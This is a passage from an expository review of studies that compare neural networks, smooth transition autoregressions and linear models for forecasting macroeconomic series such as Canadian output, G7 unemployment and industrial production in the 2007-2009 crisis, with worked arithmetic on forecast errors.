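With three predictors, the linear model's RMSE was 1.899 and the refitted network's was 1.575. Their MSEs, 3.61 and 2.48, differ by 1.13. To account for this difference, the linear model would have to miss the true curve by about 1.06 percentage points (the square root of 1.13) in a typical quarter. For the pair with the 19 per cent gain, it would have to miss by 1.21 points.

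That is a lot for a bend at zero to explain. In the extreme case, like Cover's, positive spreads have no effect. To match the average slope of about 0.8 in the Canadian regressions, each point of spread below zero would then have to lower growth by 1.6 points. If spreads are normally distributed around zero, the best straight line misses this curve by 0.8 × 0.6 × the standard deviation of the spread. Tkacz and Hu's regression on the spread implies that this standard deviation was 0.73 times that of annual growth, or roughly 1.5 to 1.8 points if growth had a standard deviation of 2 to 2.5. The straight line's error would be 0.7 to 0.9 points, and removing it would lower the RMSE from 1.899 by 8 to 11 per cent.

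So even complete asymmetry of this kind would explain only about half to two thirds of the 17 per cent gain. The rest would have to come from other nonlinear effects, luck or the linear model's overprediction after 1991.

The gain is even smaller if the test period contains few quarters on the steep part of the curve. Suppose the linear model misses by 1.5 points after very tight money and is exactly right otherwise, and the perfect network has an RMSE of 1.575.

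| Quarters after very tight money, out of 49 | Linear RMSE | Network's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.84 | 15% |
| 10 | 1.71 | 8% |
| 5 | 1.65 | 4% |
| 2 | 1.60 | 2% |

The lower rows may be more accurate for an asymmetry that appears mainly when money is very tight, because Canada had only one recession in the test period.

A real network learns the curve imperfectly, and its estimation error reduces the gain. By the approximation used earlier for overfitting, each extra weight raises the MSE by the noise variance divided by the number of training quarters. The three-predictor network had 11 weights and the regression had 4. With a noise variance of 2.48 and 69 training quarters, the seven extra weights add 2.48 × 7/69 = 0.25 to the MSE. In the row with five quarters, the average of m² is only 0.23, so the network would on average forecast slightly worse than the straight line even though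 the asymmetry was real.

Comparing the two models' forecasts provides another check. If the network had fitted the true curve, the typical gap between its forecasts and the linear ones would also be about 1.06 points. Since the forecasts were almost the same in troughs, the gap would have to be larger at other times, about 1.3 points if a third of the quarters were troughs. A smaller gap would mean that part of the gain came from luck, or from slightly smaller network errors where both models were wrong.

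### The same explanation for Chinese construction

Tkacz and Hu wrote cautiously that the gains "seem to originate from the ability of neural networks to capture asymmetric relationships", and they had at least a fitted curve to support this. Four years later, Aryal and Wang (2003) used the same sentence in both the abstract and the conclusion of *Neural Network Forecasting of the Production Level of Chinese Construction Industry*, although their study included no interest rates, money or fitted curve.

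They forecast the ratio of construction output to China's GDP from annual data. Of the 21 observations, they used 16 to train the network, two to validate it and two to test it, which leaves one unaccounted for. The network had one input and 31 hidden units, giving it 94 weights, or almost six for every training observation.

Aryal and Wang tried 150 networks, kept ten and chose one of these. They report a correlation of 1.0000 between its forecasts and the actual values in both the validation and the test data. But each of these data sets has only two observations, so the correlation must be 1 or −1 unless one of the series is constant. The result therefore shows only that the forecasts moved in the same direction as the actual values.

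They report an RMSE of 0.0078 for the network and 0.0116 for an ARIMA model from their earlier work, which makes the network's error 33 per cent lower. They give the reduction as 49 per cent in their headline result, but that is how much larger ARIMA's error was than the network's. Their results table includes both percentages, −49.35 beside the network and +33.05 beside ARIMA, but they use only the first in the text.

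A gain of 33 per cent means very little over a two-year test period, though it would still be impressive over a long one. If both RMSEs come from the same two years and the models are equally accurate, with independent and normally distributed errors, the network would show a gain at least this large about 31 per cent of the time.

Aryal and Wang did not check for asymmetry, which they could have done by plotting the network's forecast against its input or by adding a threshold term to a linear regression. The function the network learned may not have been strongly curved, because they trained it for only 100 passes and its error on the training data, 0.0122, was larger than its error in the test. A linear regression on the same input would have shown whether the network's curved functions improved the forecast.

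## Stock, Watson and Teräsvirta: comparisons over many series

The studies of Canadian output and Chinese construction each tested networks on a single series. A network may beat a linear model on one series by chance. Suppose the two models are equally accurate in the long run, but their relative RMSE varies randomly around 1 across test periods, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A researcher who tests one series then has a 16 per cent chance of finding a gain of at least 10 per cent. If twenty researchers each test a different series, the chance that at least one of them finds such a gain is 97 per cent. That result is probably also the easiest to publish.

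Testing the same models on many series and reporting every result removes most of this luck. Over 215 independent series, the average relative RMSE would have a standard deviation of 0.007. But economic series are related, since one recession affects nearly all of them. If the relative RMSEs of any two series have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises to 0.032, and the average is only about as precise as one over ten independent series. The results of a large comparison can therefore depend on the period it covers.

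### 215 US series

Stock and Watson (1998), in *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models for Forecasting Macroeconomic Time Series*, tried 49 methods on 215 monthly US series from 1959 to 1996. Each method forecast a series using only its own past. The methods fell into four classes: autoregressions, exponential smoothing (an average of past values that gives recent ones more weight), neural networks, and smooth transition autoregressions (STAR), whose weights shift gradually from one set of values to another.

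According to Kock and Teräsvirta, Stock and Watson forecast series that included production, consumption, money, credit and stock returns. They began forecasting each series once it had 120 months of data. Each month, they forecast one, six and twelve months ahead, using a separate model for each horizon and only the data up to that month. If a forecast fell outside the range of past values, they replaced it with the series' average.

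The best single method was an autoregression with a unit-root pretest, a statistical test that decides whether to use a linear model of levels or one of monthly changes. A series has a unit root if shocks to it never fade. In the simplest autoregression, y(t) = a + b·y(t−1) + e(t), this means that b equals 1. If b is 0.9, only 28 per cent of a shock is left after twelve months. When b is 1, modelling changes works better, because estimates of b from levels tend to be too low and the forecasts then return to the old average too fast. But a model of changes misses the return to the average that occurs when b is well below 1.

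Kock and Teräsvirta report rankings of 63 methods, including combinations. The best network ranked about tenth, and the best STAR model usually ranked lower. The best linear models beat the STAR models, and they beat the networks at six and twelve months but not at one. The Canadian results show the reverse pattern, with the networks' large gains coming a year ahead. Both results could be right, because the Canadian networks used interest rates, which take time to affect output. But the US study gives no evidence that nonlinear patterns in a series' own past help forecast it a year ahead.

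Stock published relative forecast errors for five US series in a chapter of *A Companion to Theoretical Econometrics*. The forecasts are six months ahead and run from March 1971 to June 1996, and the benchmark is an autoregression with four lags. Both neural networks have two hidden units in the first layer, and the larger one also has one in a second layer.

| Series | Autoregression with pretest | Network, one layer | Network, two layers | STAR in changes |
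|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Inflation | 0.84 | 1.76 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Treasury bill rate | 1.07 | 9.72 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Industrial production | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Inventories | 1.01 | 1.54 | 1.25 | 1.03 |

The one-layer network had larger errors than the benchmark, a four-lag autoregression, on all five series. The two-layer network cut the error by 1 per cent on two series and raised it by 7 to 25 per cent on the other three. STAR cut the error for inflation by 11 per cent, but this does not show that nonlinearity helped, because a linear autoregression with a pretest, which also chose its number of lags from the data, cut it by 16 per cent.

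The figure of 9.72 for the Treasury bill rate means an RMSE of about 17 percentage points. A few absurd forecasts could account for this, since the RMSE would be as high if ten of the 304 forecasts missed by 93 points each and the rest were as good as the autoregression's. An average of relative errors across series can therefore make networks look much worse than they usually are, so it helps to look at the spread of results as well.

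### Averaging the forecasts

Stock and Watson got better forecasts than the best single method by combining it with others. According to Kock and Teräsvirta, the combination of all the nonlinear forecasts was among the five most accurate methods in just over half of all cases one month ahead, by far the highest share of any method. A method ranked at random would make the top five in 8 per cent of cases. At six and twelve months the combination's share was 30 to 34 per cent, and combinations of linear forecasts did about as well.

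How much averaging helps depends on how closely the errors are correlated. If n forecasts have the same error variance σ² and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the simple average has error variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With ρ = 0.8 and 15 forecasts, the RMSE falls by 10 per cent. Networks can gain more from combining than linear models, because different networks trained on the same data often disagree. Part of the combination's success therefore probably came from cancelling the networks' estimation errors. But if the true relationships were linear, this could make the networks about as accurate as a good linear model, but hardly much more accurate. The lead at one month, which also held against combinations of linear models, is therefore fair evidence that some series were nonlinear.

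Kock and Teräsvirta conclude that the nonlinearity was real but too diffuse for a single model to capture. They cite a similar result for US industrial production, which Jaditz, Riddick and Sayers forecast from the most similar past episodes. Those forecasts were not the best individually, but combining them gave superior ones. Diffuse nonlinearity doesn't fit well with one strong asymmetry, which a single STAR model should capture.

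### Euro-area series

In *Instability and non-linearity in the EMU*, Marcellino (2002) used Stock and Watson's programs to compare 58 models on 480 monthly series from 11 euro-area countries. The models again used only each series' own past. The data began in 1982, and the test period ran from January 1994 to August 1997, with forecasts one, three and six months ahead.

Autoregressions had the lowest squared errors on average across all series, and the best network ranked 35th. Retraining the networks from other starting weights didn't change this. Yet networks had the lowest squared error on more series than autoregressions did: 27 per cent of them one and three months ahead, and 32 per cent six months ahead. Marcellino adds that Stock and Watson's tables contain a similar pattern for the United States.

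This is partly because Marcellino entered many networks. The table compares each class's share of the 58 entries with its share of wins.

| Class | Entries | Share of entries | Wins, 1 month | Wins, 3 months | Wins, 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 18 | 31% | 23% | 20% | 23% |
| Exponential smoothing | 3 | 5% | 11% | 9% | 11% |
| No change | 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Autoregression with drifting weights | 9 | 16% | 13% | 10% | 6% |
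| STAR | 12 | 21% | 25% | 28% | 23% |
| Neural network | 15 | 26% | 27% | 27% | 32% |

At the one- and three-month horizons, the 15 neural network entries won about as often as they would have if winners were picked at random. STAR models did slightly better than chance at every horizon, and the three exponential smoothing entries won about twice as often as expected by chance.

Counting wins also favors erratic models, because a model whose errors vary widely from series to series will often come first even if it also often comes near the bottom. The next table gives relative RMSE six months ahead for one model from each of four classes, converted from Marcellino's squared errors. The first and last figures in each row are the 10th and 90th percentiles across the series.

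| Model | Lowest tenth | Median | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, lags chosen from the data | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Autoregression with drifting weights | 0.79 | 1.02 | 1.40 |
| STAR | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| Neural network | 0.69 | 1.14 | 2.03 |

The network cut the error by 31 per cent or more on a tenth of the series and at least doubled it on another tenth. The test covers only about seven separate half-years, so an erratic model will look excellent on some series by luck, though some of the large gains may be real.

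Large gains on a few series are useful only if a forecaster can tell beforehand which series they will be. Marcellino's results for three variables give some guidance. Networks gave the best unemployment forecasts in four of ten countries at one month and in five of ten at three and six months. Averaged across countries, the lowest squared errors for unemployment came from a model with drifting weights at one month and from STAR models at three and six months. Results for the other two variables are less consistent. For industrial production, STAR was best in seven of 11 countries at one month and in none at six months, while networks were best in one country at one month and in six at six months. For inflation, networks were best in six countries at one month, two at three months and five at six months. It is hard to see why the best model should change so much with the horizon, and luck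 seems the more likely reason.

Some of the nonlinear models' success also came from relationships that changed over time. Marcellino picked out 134 series for which a statistical test rejected constant weights. In forecasts three months ahead, STAR and the models with drifting weights together did best on 51 per cent of these series, compared with 38 per cent of all series. The networks did best on 20 per cent of these series, compared with 27 per cent of all series.

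Marcellino (2002), in *Forecasting EMU Macroeconomic Variables*, forecast 15 quarterly series for the euro area as a whole from 1990 to 1997. Linear models were again best on average, while STAR models and networks together were best for six of the 15 series at each horizon. Networks did well on the components of GDP. They had the lowest average absolute error in nine of 18 cases, but no method stood out by squared error, as one would expect if the networks' forecasts were usually close but sometimes far off.

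In this second study, Marcellino also combined forecasts, giving each model a weight proportional to (1/MSE)ʷ, where MSE is the model's past mean squared error. With w = 0 all models count equally, and with w = 5 the models with the lowest past errors dominate. Equal weights did best among the combinations but ranked only third or fourth overall. Choosing the model that had forecast best over the previous three years never ranked in the top ten. A good three-year record was evidently a poor guide to the next quarter, which is a reason to distrust a network chosen for its results over a short period.

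### A model with a single switch

A smooth transition autoregression is a linear model with two sets of weights and a curve that moves it from one to the other. With one lag it reads

y(t) = a + b·y(t−1) + [a* + b*·y(t−1)] × G(t) + e(t)

G(t) = 1 / (1 + exp[−γ(s(t) − c)])

The curve G is the logistic function that networks use. The switching variable s(t) might be the change in the series over the past six months. As s goes from far below c to far above it, G rises from near 0 to near 1, and the weights shift from a and b to a + a* and b + b*. The parameter γ sets how abrupt this shift is. At γ = 0, G is always one half and the model is linear, while a very large γ gives a sudden threshold like the one in Galbraith and Tkacz's equations for the yield spread.

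This model suits unemployment, which tends to rise quickly in recessions and fall slowly afterwards. For an invented example, let y be the monthly change in the unemployment rate and s the six-month change, with a = a* = 0, b = 0.2, b* = 0.6, c = 0.5 and γ = 10.

| Change in unemployment over six months | G | Weight on last month's change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| +0.3 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
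| +0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +0.7 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| +1.0 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

If unemployment has been climbing fast and rose by another 0.1 points last month, the model forecasts a further rise of 0.08 points. If unemployment has been falling and fell by 0.1 points last month, it forecasts a further fall of only 0.02 points. A reader can see from the weights exactly where this asymmetry lies, which is rarely possible with a neural network.

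### Forty-seven series from the G7

Stock and Watson, and later Marcellino, ran many versions of each model on every series, but they mostly fixed each version's form in advance. In *Linear models, smooth transition autoregressions, and neural networks for forecasting macroeconomic time series*, Teräsvirta, van Dijk and Medeiros (2005) asked whether nonlinear models would do better if a researcher built them with care. For each series they used one specification per model class and updated it as new data came in.

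The study covered seven monthly variables in the G7 countries: industrial production, unemployment, export volumes, import volumes, inflation, narrow money and the short-term interest rate. Two series were too short, which left 47. As Kock and Teräsvirta explain, the researchers first tested whether a linear model was adequate and used a nonlinear one only if the test rejected the linear model. They repeated this every 12 months, so a series could have a linear model in some years and a nonlinear one in others. For some series the tests never rejected the linear model. The researchers forecast one, three, six and 12 months ahead, and for the longer forecasts they fed earlier predictions back into the model.

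STAR generally beat the linear autoregression and was the best model class overall by RMSE, though other models were clearly better for some combinations of variable and country. As in Marcellino's study, it did well on unemployment. The carefully built STAR models also beat several STAR models whose form the team had fixed in advance, which may explain why STAR did worse in the earlier comparisons. Part of the benefit of careful building presumably came from using a linear model whenever the data did not support a nonlinear one.

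The results for networks were mixed. Teräsvirta and colleagues built some networks with Medeiros and Teräsvirta's method, which uses statistical tests to decide when to add hidden units, and others with Bayesian regularization, which penalizes large weights. Bayesian regularization estimates the size of the penalty from the training data, so it needs no validation sample. At long horizons, the regularized networks forecast more accurately than those built up by tests, but neither kind matched STAR overall.

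A likely reason is that recursive forecasts can explode, a problem for which Kock and Teräsvirta cite this study. Suppose the direct link puts a weight of 1.1 on last month's value. The hidden units can offset the excess over 1 within the range of the training data, but outside that range their curves are flat, so any further deviation grows by 10 per cent a month and is 3.1 times as large after a year. If a penalty holds the weight to 0.95, the deviation shrinks to 0.54 times its original size over the same period. The two forecasts differ by only 15 per cent of the original deviation after one month, so the penalty matters much more at long horizons.

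### The size and the direction of change

Heravi, Osborn and Birchenhall (2004), in *Linear versus neural network forecasts for European industrial production series*, compared neural networks with linear autoregressions on 24 series for industrial sectors in Germany, France and the United Kingdom. They forecast the annual change in monthly output and kept the last two years of data, up to 1995, for testing. They used networks with one hidden layer and fitted a separate network and linear model for each forecast horizon.

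The linear models generally had lower RMSEs at horizons of up to a year. At horizons of up to six months, the networks were better at predicting whether output would be higher or lower than a year earlier. These results are compatible. If output falls by 0.5 per cent, a linear forecast of a 0.2 per cent rise is closer than a network's forecast of a 2 per cent fall, but only the network's forecast is right about the direction. In the Canadian study, by contrast, the networks had lower RMSEs but were no better at predicting direction a year ahead.

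Two years is a short test period for forecasts of overlapping annual changes. European industry was also mostly recovering from the 1993 recession, so a model that tended to predict growth would have got many signs right even if it couldn't predict turning points.

Heravi and colleagues also compared forecasts for the minority of series that showed substantial nonlinearity in the training data. The linear models had the lower RMSE here too, although the networks should have done better on these series if they gain by capturing nonlinear relationships. Either the nonlinearity was too weak to help, or it did not last into the test period, or the networks failed to learn it. Any of these would be a problem for a forecaster who chooses a network because a test has rejected linearity.

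### Why one switch might beat several hidden units

If a model with one switch forecasts better than a network, the simplest explanation is that the useful nonlinearity is simple and the network loses accuracy by estimating a more flexible form than necessary. The G7 study supports this, as does the wider spread of the network's errors in the euro-area data. Kock and Teräsvirta also describe a later comparison by Kock (2009) on 47 series from the G7 and Scandinavia, which included a polynomial model, another very flexible form. The polynomial model did about as well as the networks, which suggests that the problem is flexibility in general rather than the particular curves that networks use.

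STAR models and neural networks differ in form as well as in their number of weights. With three lags, a STAR model has ten values to estimate, counting γ and c. A network with direct links has nine if it has one hidden unit and 14 if it has two. But the switching variable in a STAR model is specified, whereas a network's hidden units depend on weighted sums of the lags, and those weights must be estimated. A hidden unit raises or lowers the forecast, while the switch in a STAR model can change how strongly the forecast depends on past values. A network needs several units to imitate that, so STAR may forecast better because it has the right form and not only because it is small.

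The case is weaker outside the G7 study. In Stock and Watson, the best STAR model usually ranked below the best network, and linear models beat both at six and twelve months. In Marcellino's data, the typical STAR forecast was no better than a plain autoregression's. A single switch between regimes seems to help when a researcher first tests for it and checks the model carefully, but even then the gain varies a good deal between series.

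A switch in a STAR model does not have to mean asymmetry, since some versions of the model describe a change over the years or treat both extremes alike. Unemployment is the variable for which STAR did well in both the G7 and the euro-area comparisons, and asymmetry is the natural reading there, but it is between fast rises and slow falls in unemployment itself. All these models forecast a series only from its own past, so the output forecasts did not use interest rates, and the comparisons did not test whether tight money slows output more than easy money raises it.

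## Industrial production and unemployment in the crisis of 2007 to 2009

A deep recession is a fair test of whether networks gain from asymmetry. In ordinary years a curve and a straight line give similar forecasts, so even a real asymmetry may be hard to detect. Suppose the variable being forecast equals bx + cx², where x is a predictor measured from its average. A straight line misses roughly the cx² part, which becomes nine times as large when x is three times as far from its average as usual. If networks forecast better because they capture the curve, their advantage should be largest when the economy leaves its normal range, as it did in 2008.

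In *Forecasting performance of three automated modelling techniques during the economic crisis 2007–2009*, Kock and Teräsvirta (2011) forecast monthly industrial production and unemployment in the G7 countries and in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Starting in July 2007, they made forecasts for one, three, six and 12 months ahead. Each month they refitted the models to the latest 144 months of data. They used a window this long because shorter ones made the networks less stable.

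They had reason to expect good results. They cite Ahmed and colleagues, who compared machine learning methods on 1,045 monthly series and found that the same type of network performed best. But their own data began in August 1994, so the early windows contained nothing like the collapse of 2008, and a network can learn the shape of a curve only from data that contain it. Their models, like Stock and Watson's, used only each series' own past values, so the results do not test the effect of interest rates.

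### Random hidden units

Kock and Teräsvirta needed a new model for every series every month, which would have taken a long time with the usual search for weights. They used a faster method that Halbert White, Swanson's co-author, had proposed in 2006. The weights inside a network's hidden units make it hard to fit. Once those are fixed, each unit is another predictor, and linear regression can estimate the remaining weights. White proposed drawing the inner weights at random many times and then selecting the useful units.

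Kock and Teräsvirta's version of a hidden unit can be written

G = 1 / (1 + exp[−(g/s)(x − c)])

where x is a randomly weighted sum of the last six values and s is its standard deviation. They drew the centre c from the middle 80 per cent of the range of x, and the steepness g from 21 values between 1 and 87. If x is a tenth of a standard deviation above the centre, a unit with g = 1 gives 0.52 and one with g = 87 gives 0.9998. The pool therefore contained both gentle curves and abrupt switches.

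In most cases they drew 1,200 units and added the six past values themselves, which made 1,206 candidates for 144 observations. An ordinary regression on all of them is impossible, so they compared three selection methods:

- QuickNet, White's own method, repeatedly adds the candidate most strongly correlated with the errors that remain. After ten additions it uses cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to nine tenths of the data and tests it on the rest, to decide how many to keep. A one-way version stops adding candidates when a statistical test finds no more nonlinearity.
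- The marginal bridge estimator runs a small regression on each candidate separately, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero, and builds the model from the survivors.
- Autometrics starts with large groups of candidates and removes the insignificant ones along many different paths. It accepts a model only if its errors pass a set of diagnostic tests.

For industrial production, QuickNet kept seven candidates on average, Autometrics five and the bridge estimator four. Nearly all were hidden units. Every method could also have chosen past values, but fewer than one in ten QuickNet models would have contained any, so most QuickNet networks had no linear part.

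### Forecasts in the millions

Before any correction, QuickNet's forecasts of industrial production one month ahead had an average relative RMSE of about one million. The figure for Autometrics was 29 at one month ahead and 200 million at twelve months.

A few absurd forecasts are enough to inflate the RMSE, because it squares each error, as happened with the Treasury bill rate in Stock and Watson's comparison. One country can also dominate the average. Almost all of Autometrics' average relative RMSE of 29 came from the United Kingdom, where it was 302. The average for the other ten countries was about 1.5.

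*Forecasting Macroeconomic Variables using Neural Network Models and Three Automated Model Selection* (Kock and Teräsvirta, 2011), a companion study, traces these forecasts to pairs of nearly identical hidden units with large weights of opposite sign. For example, if two units have weights of +1,000 and −1,000, and their outputs never differ by more than 0.001 in the training data, together they change the fitted values by at most 1 point. If the economy then enters a range where the outputs differ by 0.05, the pair changes the forecast by 50 points. A recursive forecast feeds this error back into the model.

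Networks can also react too little to values outside their normal range, because their hidden units level off at extremes. A network without a linear part may give almost the same forecast after a severe fall in production as after a catastrophic one.

To remove absurd forecasts, Kock and Teräsvirta used two versions of Swanson and White's insanity filter. Both reject a forecast if the predicted change is larger than any change over the same number of months in the training window. One version replaces a rejected forecast with the last observed change, and the other with the linear autoregression's forecast.

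The choice of substitute forecast can matter more than the network. For British industrial production one month ahead, Autometrics' relative RMSE of 302 fell to 0.94 with the linear substitute and to 0.71 with the last observed change. The substitute forecasts account for the entire difference between gains of 6 and 29 per cent.

In a crisis, the filter can reject a correct forecast along with the absurd ones, because it rules out any fall in production larger than those of the past 12 years. Replacing rejected forecasts with linear ones also pulls the relative RMSE towards 1, so filtered results understate how differently the two kinds of model behaved.

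### Industrial production

The table gives the average relative RMSE of recursive forecasts for the 11 countries, with a recursive linear autoregression as the benchmark. Linear forecasts replace the rejected forecasts.

| Selection method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuickNet | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| One-way QuickNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Marginal bridge | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
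| Autometrics | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.10 |

The best result is a gain of less than 1 per cent, and at 12 months every network did worse than the straight line.

Japan had the least accurate linear forecasts of the 11 countries. QuickNet's RMSE for Japan was 25 per cent lower than the linear model's at one month ahead but 36 per cent higher at twelve. The filter did not change any of these QuickNet forecasts.

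QuickNet's gains over the linear model came mostly from avoiding a few extreme forecasts that the linear model made. When Kock and Teräsvirta applied the filter to the linear forecasts too, using the last observed change, the linear model's RMSE fell by 22 per cent. Against these filtered forecasts, QuickNet's gain was only 3 per cent at one month, and its 8 per cent gain at three months disappeared. Although the original one-month gain looks like the advantage one would expect in a slump, the flat ends of QuickNet's hidden units could explain why it avoided the extreme forecasts, even without any asymmetry in Japanese production.

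The loss at 12 months came largely from forecasting recursively. QuickNet's direct forecasts at that horizon had an RMSE 25 per cent below the recursive linear model's, but a direct linear model did better, with an RMSE 30 per cent below the same benchmark.

Because hidden units are nonlinear, a network's recursive forecasts have to average over simulated future shocks. Kock and Teräsvirta drew these shocks at random from the model's past errors. For forecasts made in 2008, most of those errors came from calmer years, so the simulations would rarely have included shocks as large as the real ones.

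Twelve months ahead, the most accurate forecast on average was that production would stay at its latest level. Its RMSE was 7 per cent below the recursive linear model's, and it beat the linear model in every country except Norway. Production fell steeply and then began to recover in most countries, and a no-change forecast could not project the fall too far ahead. The study's average ranks contradict this result, because they place the no-change forecast last. They also conflict with the study's signed-rank test, which strongly favours the no-change forecast. That test compares the sizes of errors but limits the influence of a few large ones.

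British industrial production offers better evidence for networks. Three months ahead, the direct network chosen by the bridge estimator had an RMSE 30 per cent below that of a direct linear model, without any filtering. At 12 months ahead, the two were equally accurate. Autometrics selected no predictors for its direct 12-month forecasts, so it forecast the average annual change, and its RMSE was slightly lower than that of either the network or the linear model.

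### Unemployment in the crisis and over 20 years

The companion study forecast unemployment in the same 11 countries over about 20 years ending in 2009. Most of its forecasts, up to 240 per series and horizon, were for calmer years, so they allow a more direct check on whether the crisis helped the networks. The study used 600 hidden units and an expanding training window. The table again gives relative RMSE for recursive forecasts, with linear forecasts replacing the rejected ones.

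| Selection method | 1 month, 20 years | 1 month, crisis | 12 months, 20 years | 12 months, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuickNet | 1.068 | 1.077 | 1.021 | 1.014 |
| One-way QuickNet | 1.049 | 1.107 | 1.025 | 1.002 |
| Marginal bridge | 1.005 | 1.023 | 1.006 | 0.993 |
| Autometrics | 1.161 | 1.100 | 1.092 | 1.032 |

At 12 months, all four methods did slightly better relative to the linear model in the crisis than over the 20 years, but at one month three of them did worse. The improvement at 12 months is in the direction expected from asymmetry, but three of the four changes are smaller than 3 per cent and could easily be due to the different windows and pools of hidden units.

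The gain was much larger in the United States, where one-way QuickNet cut the RMSE for unemployment by 23 per cent at three months and 20 per cent at six. Almost none of this came from the filter. US unemployment roughly doubled during the crisis, and a model that allows for fast rises and slow falls could do well in such a period. But the gains were not significant in the signed-rank test, and before filtering, the same method's direct forecasts had larger errors than the linear model's.

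Norway's results are harder to reconcile with the asymmetry explanation. The crisis barely affected its unemployment rate, yet one-way QuickNet's direct forecasts at 12 months had an RMSE 26 per cent below that of a direct linear model. In Japan, a test never rejected linearity for unemployment, but all four kinds of network still forecast it better than the linear model after filtering. Testing for linearity first did not generally help in either study, although it was part of the successful procedure for building smooth transition models in the G7 comparison of 2005.

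In the companion study, Kock and Teräsvirta also tested the selection methods on data for which a network is the correct model. They generated 500 artificial series from a network with two hidden units and put the true units in the pool with 1,000 random ones. Autometrics had a one-step-ahead RMSE 11 per cent above the true model's, compared with 46 per cent for a linear autoregression and 73 per cent for the bridge estimator. But with real unemployment data, the bridge estimator did best and Autometrics did worst. This suggests that a few hidden units applied to past unemployment do not describe the real series well, or at least that the random pool rarely contained the right ones.

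Networks did better with consumer prices, which the companion study also covered. In models of the price level, the bridge estimator's direct 12-month forecasts had an RMSE 11 per cent below the direct linear model's. These networks contained all six past values and, on average, only about one hidden unit. That unit does not necessarily represent asymmetry and could instead have captured the lasting fall in inflation after the 1980s, because price levels rise almost continuously and a switch at a certain price level is therefore nearly the same as a switch at a certain date.

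### Other nonlinear models in the same recession

In *Was the Recent Downturn in US Real GDP Predictable?*, Balcilar, Gupta and colleagues found that a nonlinear model did forecast a US recession. They compared 12 models with a random walk over 1999 to 2006, using output, inflation and the three-month Treasury bill rate. They then took the best model of each type and forecast output to mid-2012, using only data up to the end of 2006.

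The successful model was a nonlinear dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, which derives output from assumptions about how households, firms and a central bank behave. It forecast that output would peak in the first quarter of 2009 and reach its trough in the third. Output actually peaked in the last quarter of 2007 and reached its trough in the second quarter of 2009, so the forecast downturn began more than a year late. The other models carried forward, including a nonlinear one that switches between two regimes, forecast continued growth.

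The neural network was not among them, because it had done badly in the earlier test. Its RMSE was 24 per cent above the random walk's at one quarter and 57 per cent above at eight. It had only 60 quarters of training data and another 20 for validation. The DSGE model had an advantage because economic theory determined the form of its curves. Its linear and nonlinear versions approximate the same economy with the same parameters, so allowing for nonlinearity required no extra parameters.

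From 1999 to 2006, the nonlinear version's average relative RMSE was 6 per cent below the linear version's. But Balcilar and colleagues did not use the linear version to forecast the crisis, so economic theory alone might have been enough to predict the downturn. The result also depended on how they removed the trend from output. With another common method, the nonlinear DSGE model was no longer the most accurate on average before the crisis, and its forecasts showed only a slight sign of the slowdown.

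Networks with random hidden units have also had some success in forecasting US output. In *Reservoir Computing for Macroeconomic Forecasting with Mixed Frequency Data*, Ballarin, Dellaportas and colleagues (2022) used networks that feed their own past states back in and have random, fixed inner weights. They fitted these networks to monthly and daily data from 1990 to 2007 and forecast quarterly growth up to the end of 2019. The networks did as well as or better than dynamic factor models, which are linear and summarize many series by a few common movements. But the recession covers only about six of the 48 test quarters, so the networks may have done well overall without forecasting the slump well.

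The broadest comparison for the crisis covers nonlinear models other than neural networks. Ferrara, Marcellino and Mogliani (2012), in *Macroeconomic forecasting during the Great Recession*, forecast 23 quarterly variables in 19 countries from 2004 to 2009 with threshold, smooth transition and regime-switching models, and with autoregressions whose weights drift over time. On average these models did not beat linear ones, even in the recession. They beat them for about 40 per cent of the series, and slightly more often before the crisis than during it. The models with drifting weights did best, which again suggests that nonlinear models gain more from allowing for gradual change than from treating rises and falls differently.

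In the published version, Marcellino, Ferrara and Mogliani (2015) interpret the recession as a series of unusually large shocks, not as a period when economic relationships became more nonlinear. If they are right, the crisis is a weaker test of networks than it first appears, because shocks that neither model can foresee could hide most of a network's real advantage. Suppose a network's errors are 20 per cent smaller than a linear model's in 27 months, but both miss by five times the linear model's usual error in three others. The network's RMSE over all 30 months is then only 5 per cent lower.

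## Experiments that isolate the effect of nonlinearity

Compared with an older regression, a modern forecasting network usually adds nonlinear functions, more predictors, a penalty on its weights and settings tuned on validation data. If it forecasts better, any of these could be the reason.

In forecasts of US output growth two quarters ahead from 2007 to 2019, for example, the neural network in *LGB+* had an RMSE 24 per cent below that of a factor regression, a linear model that condenses many series into a few common movements, called factors. A ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on its squared weights, had an RMSE 32 per cent below the factor regression's. The network's advantage over the factor regression is therefore not enough evidence to credit its hidden units.

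Swanson and White dealt with one part of this problem in the 1990s by giving linear models the same chance as networks to reselect their predictors. Two later research groups separated more of the possible causes, and they disagree about nonlinearity.

### Machine learning as a treatment

Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020), in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, tested four features of machine learning as if they were treatments in a medical trial. They started with two standard linear models, an autoregression and a factor regression that drew on 134 monthly series from FRED-MD. The four features were: nonlinearity, regularization penalties in place of factors, cross-validation in place of formulas like the Schwarz criterion, and a loss function that ignores small errors. Different combinations gave 46 models.

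The forecasts covered US industrial production, unemployment, consumer prices, housing starts and the gap between the ten-year Treasury yield and the federal funds rate. Each horizon (1, 3, 9, 12 and 24 months) had its own direct model. The test period ran from 1980 to 2017, which gave 456 forecasts for each series at each horizon.

To compare results across variables, they gave each forecast the score

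R² = 1 − squared error / variance of the series

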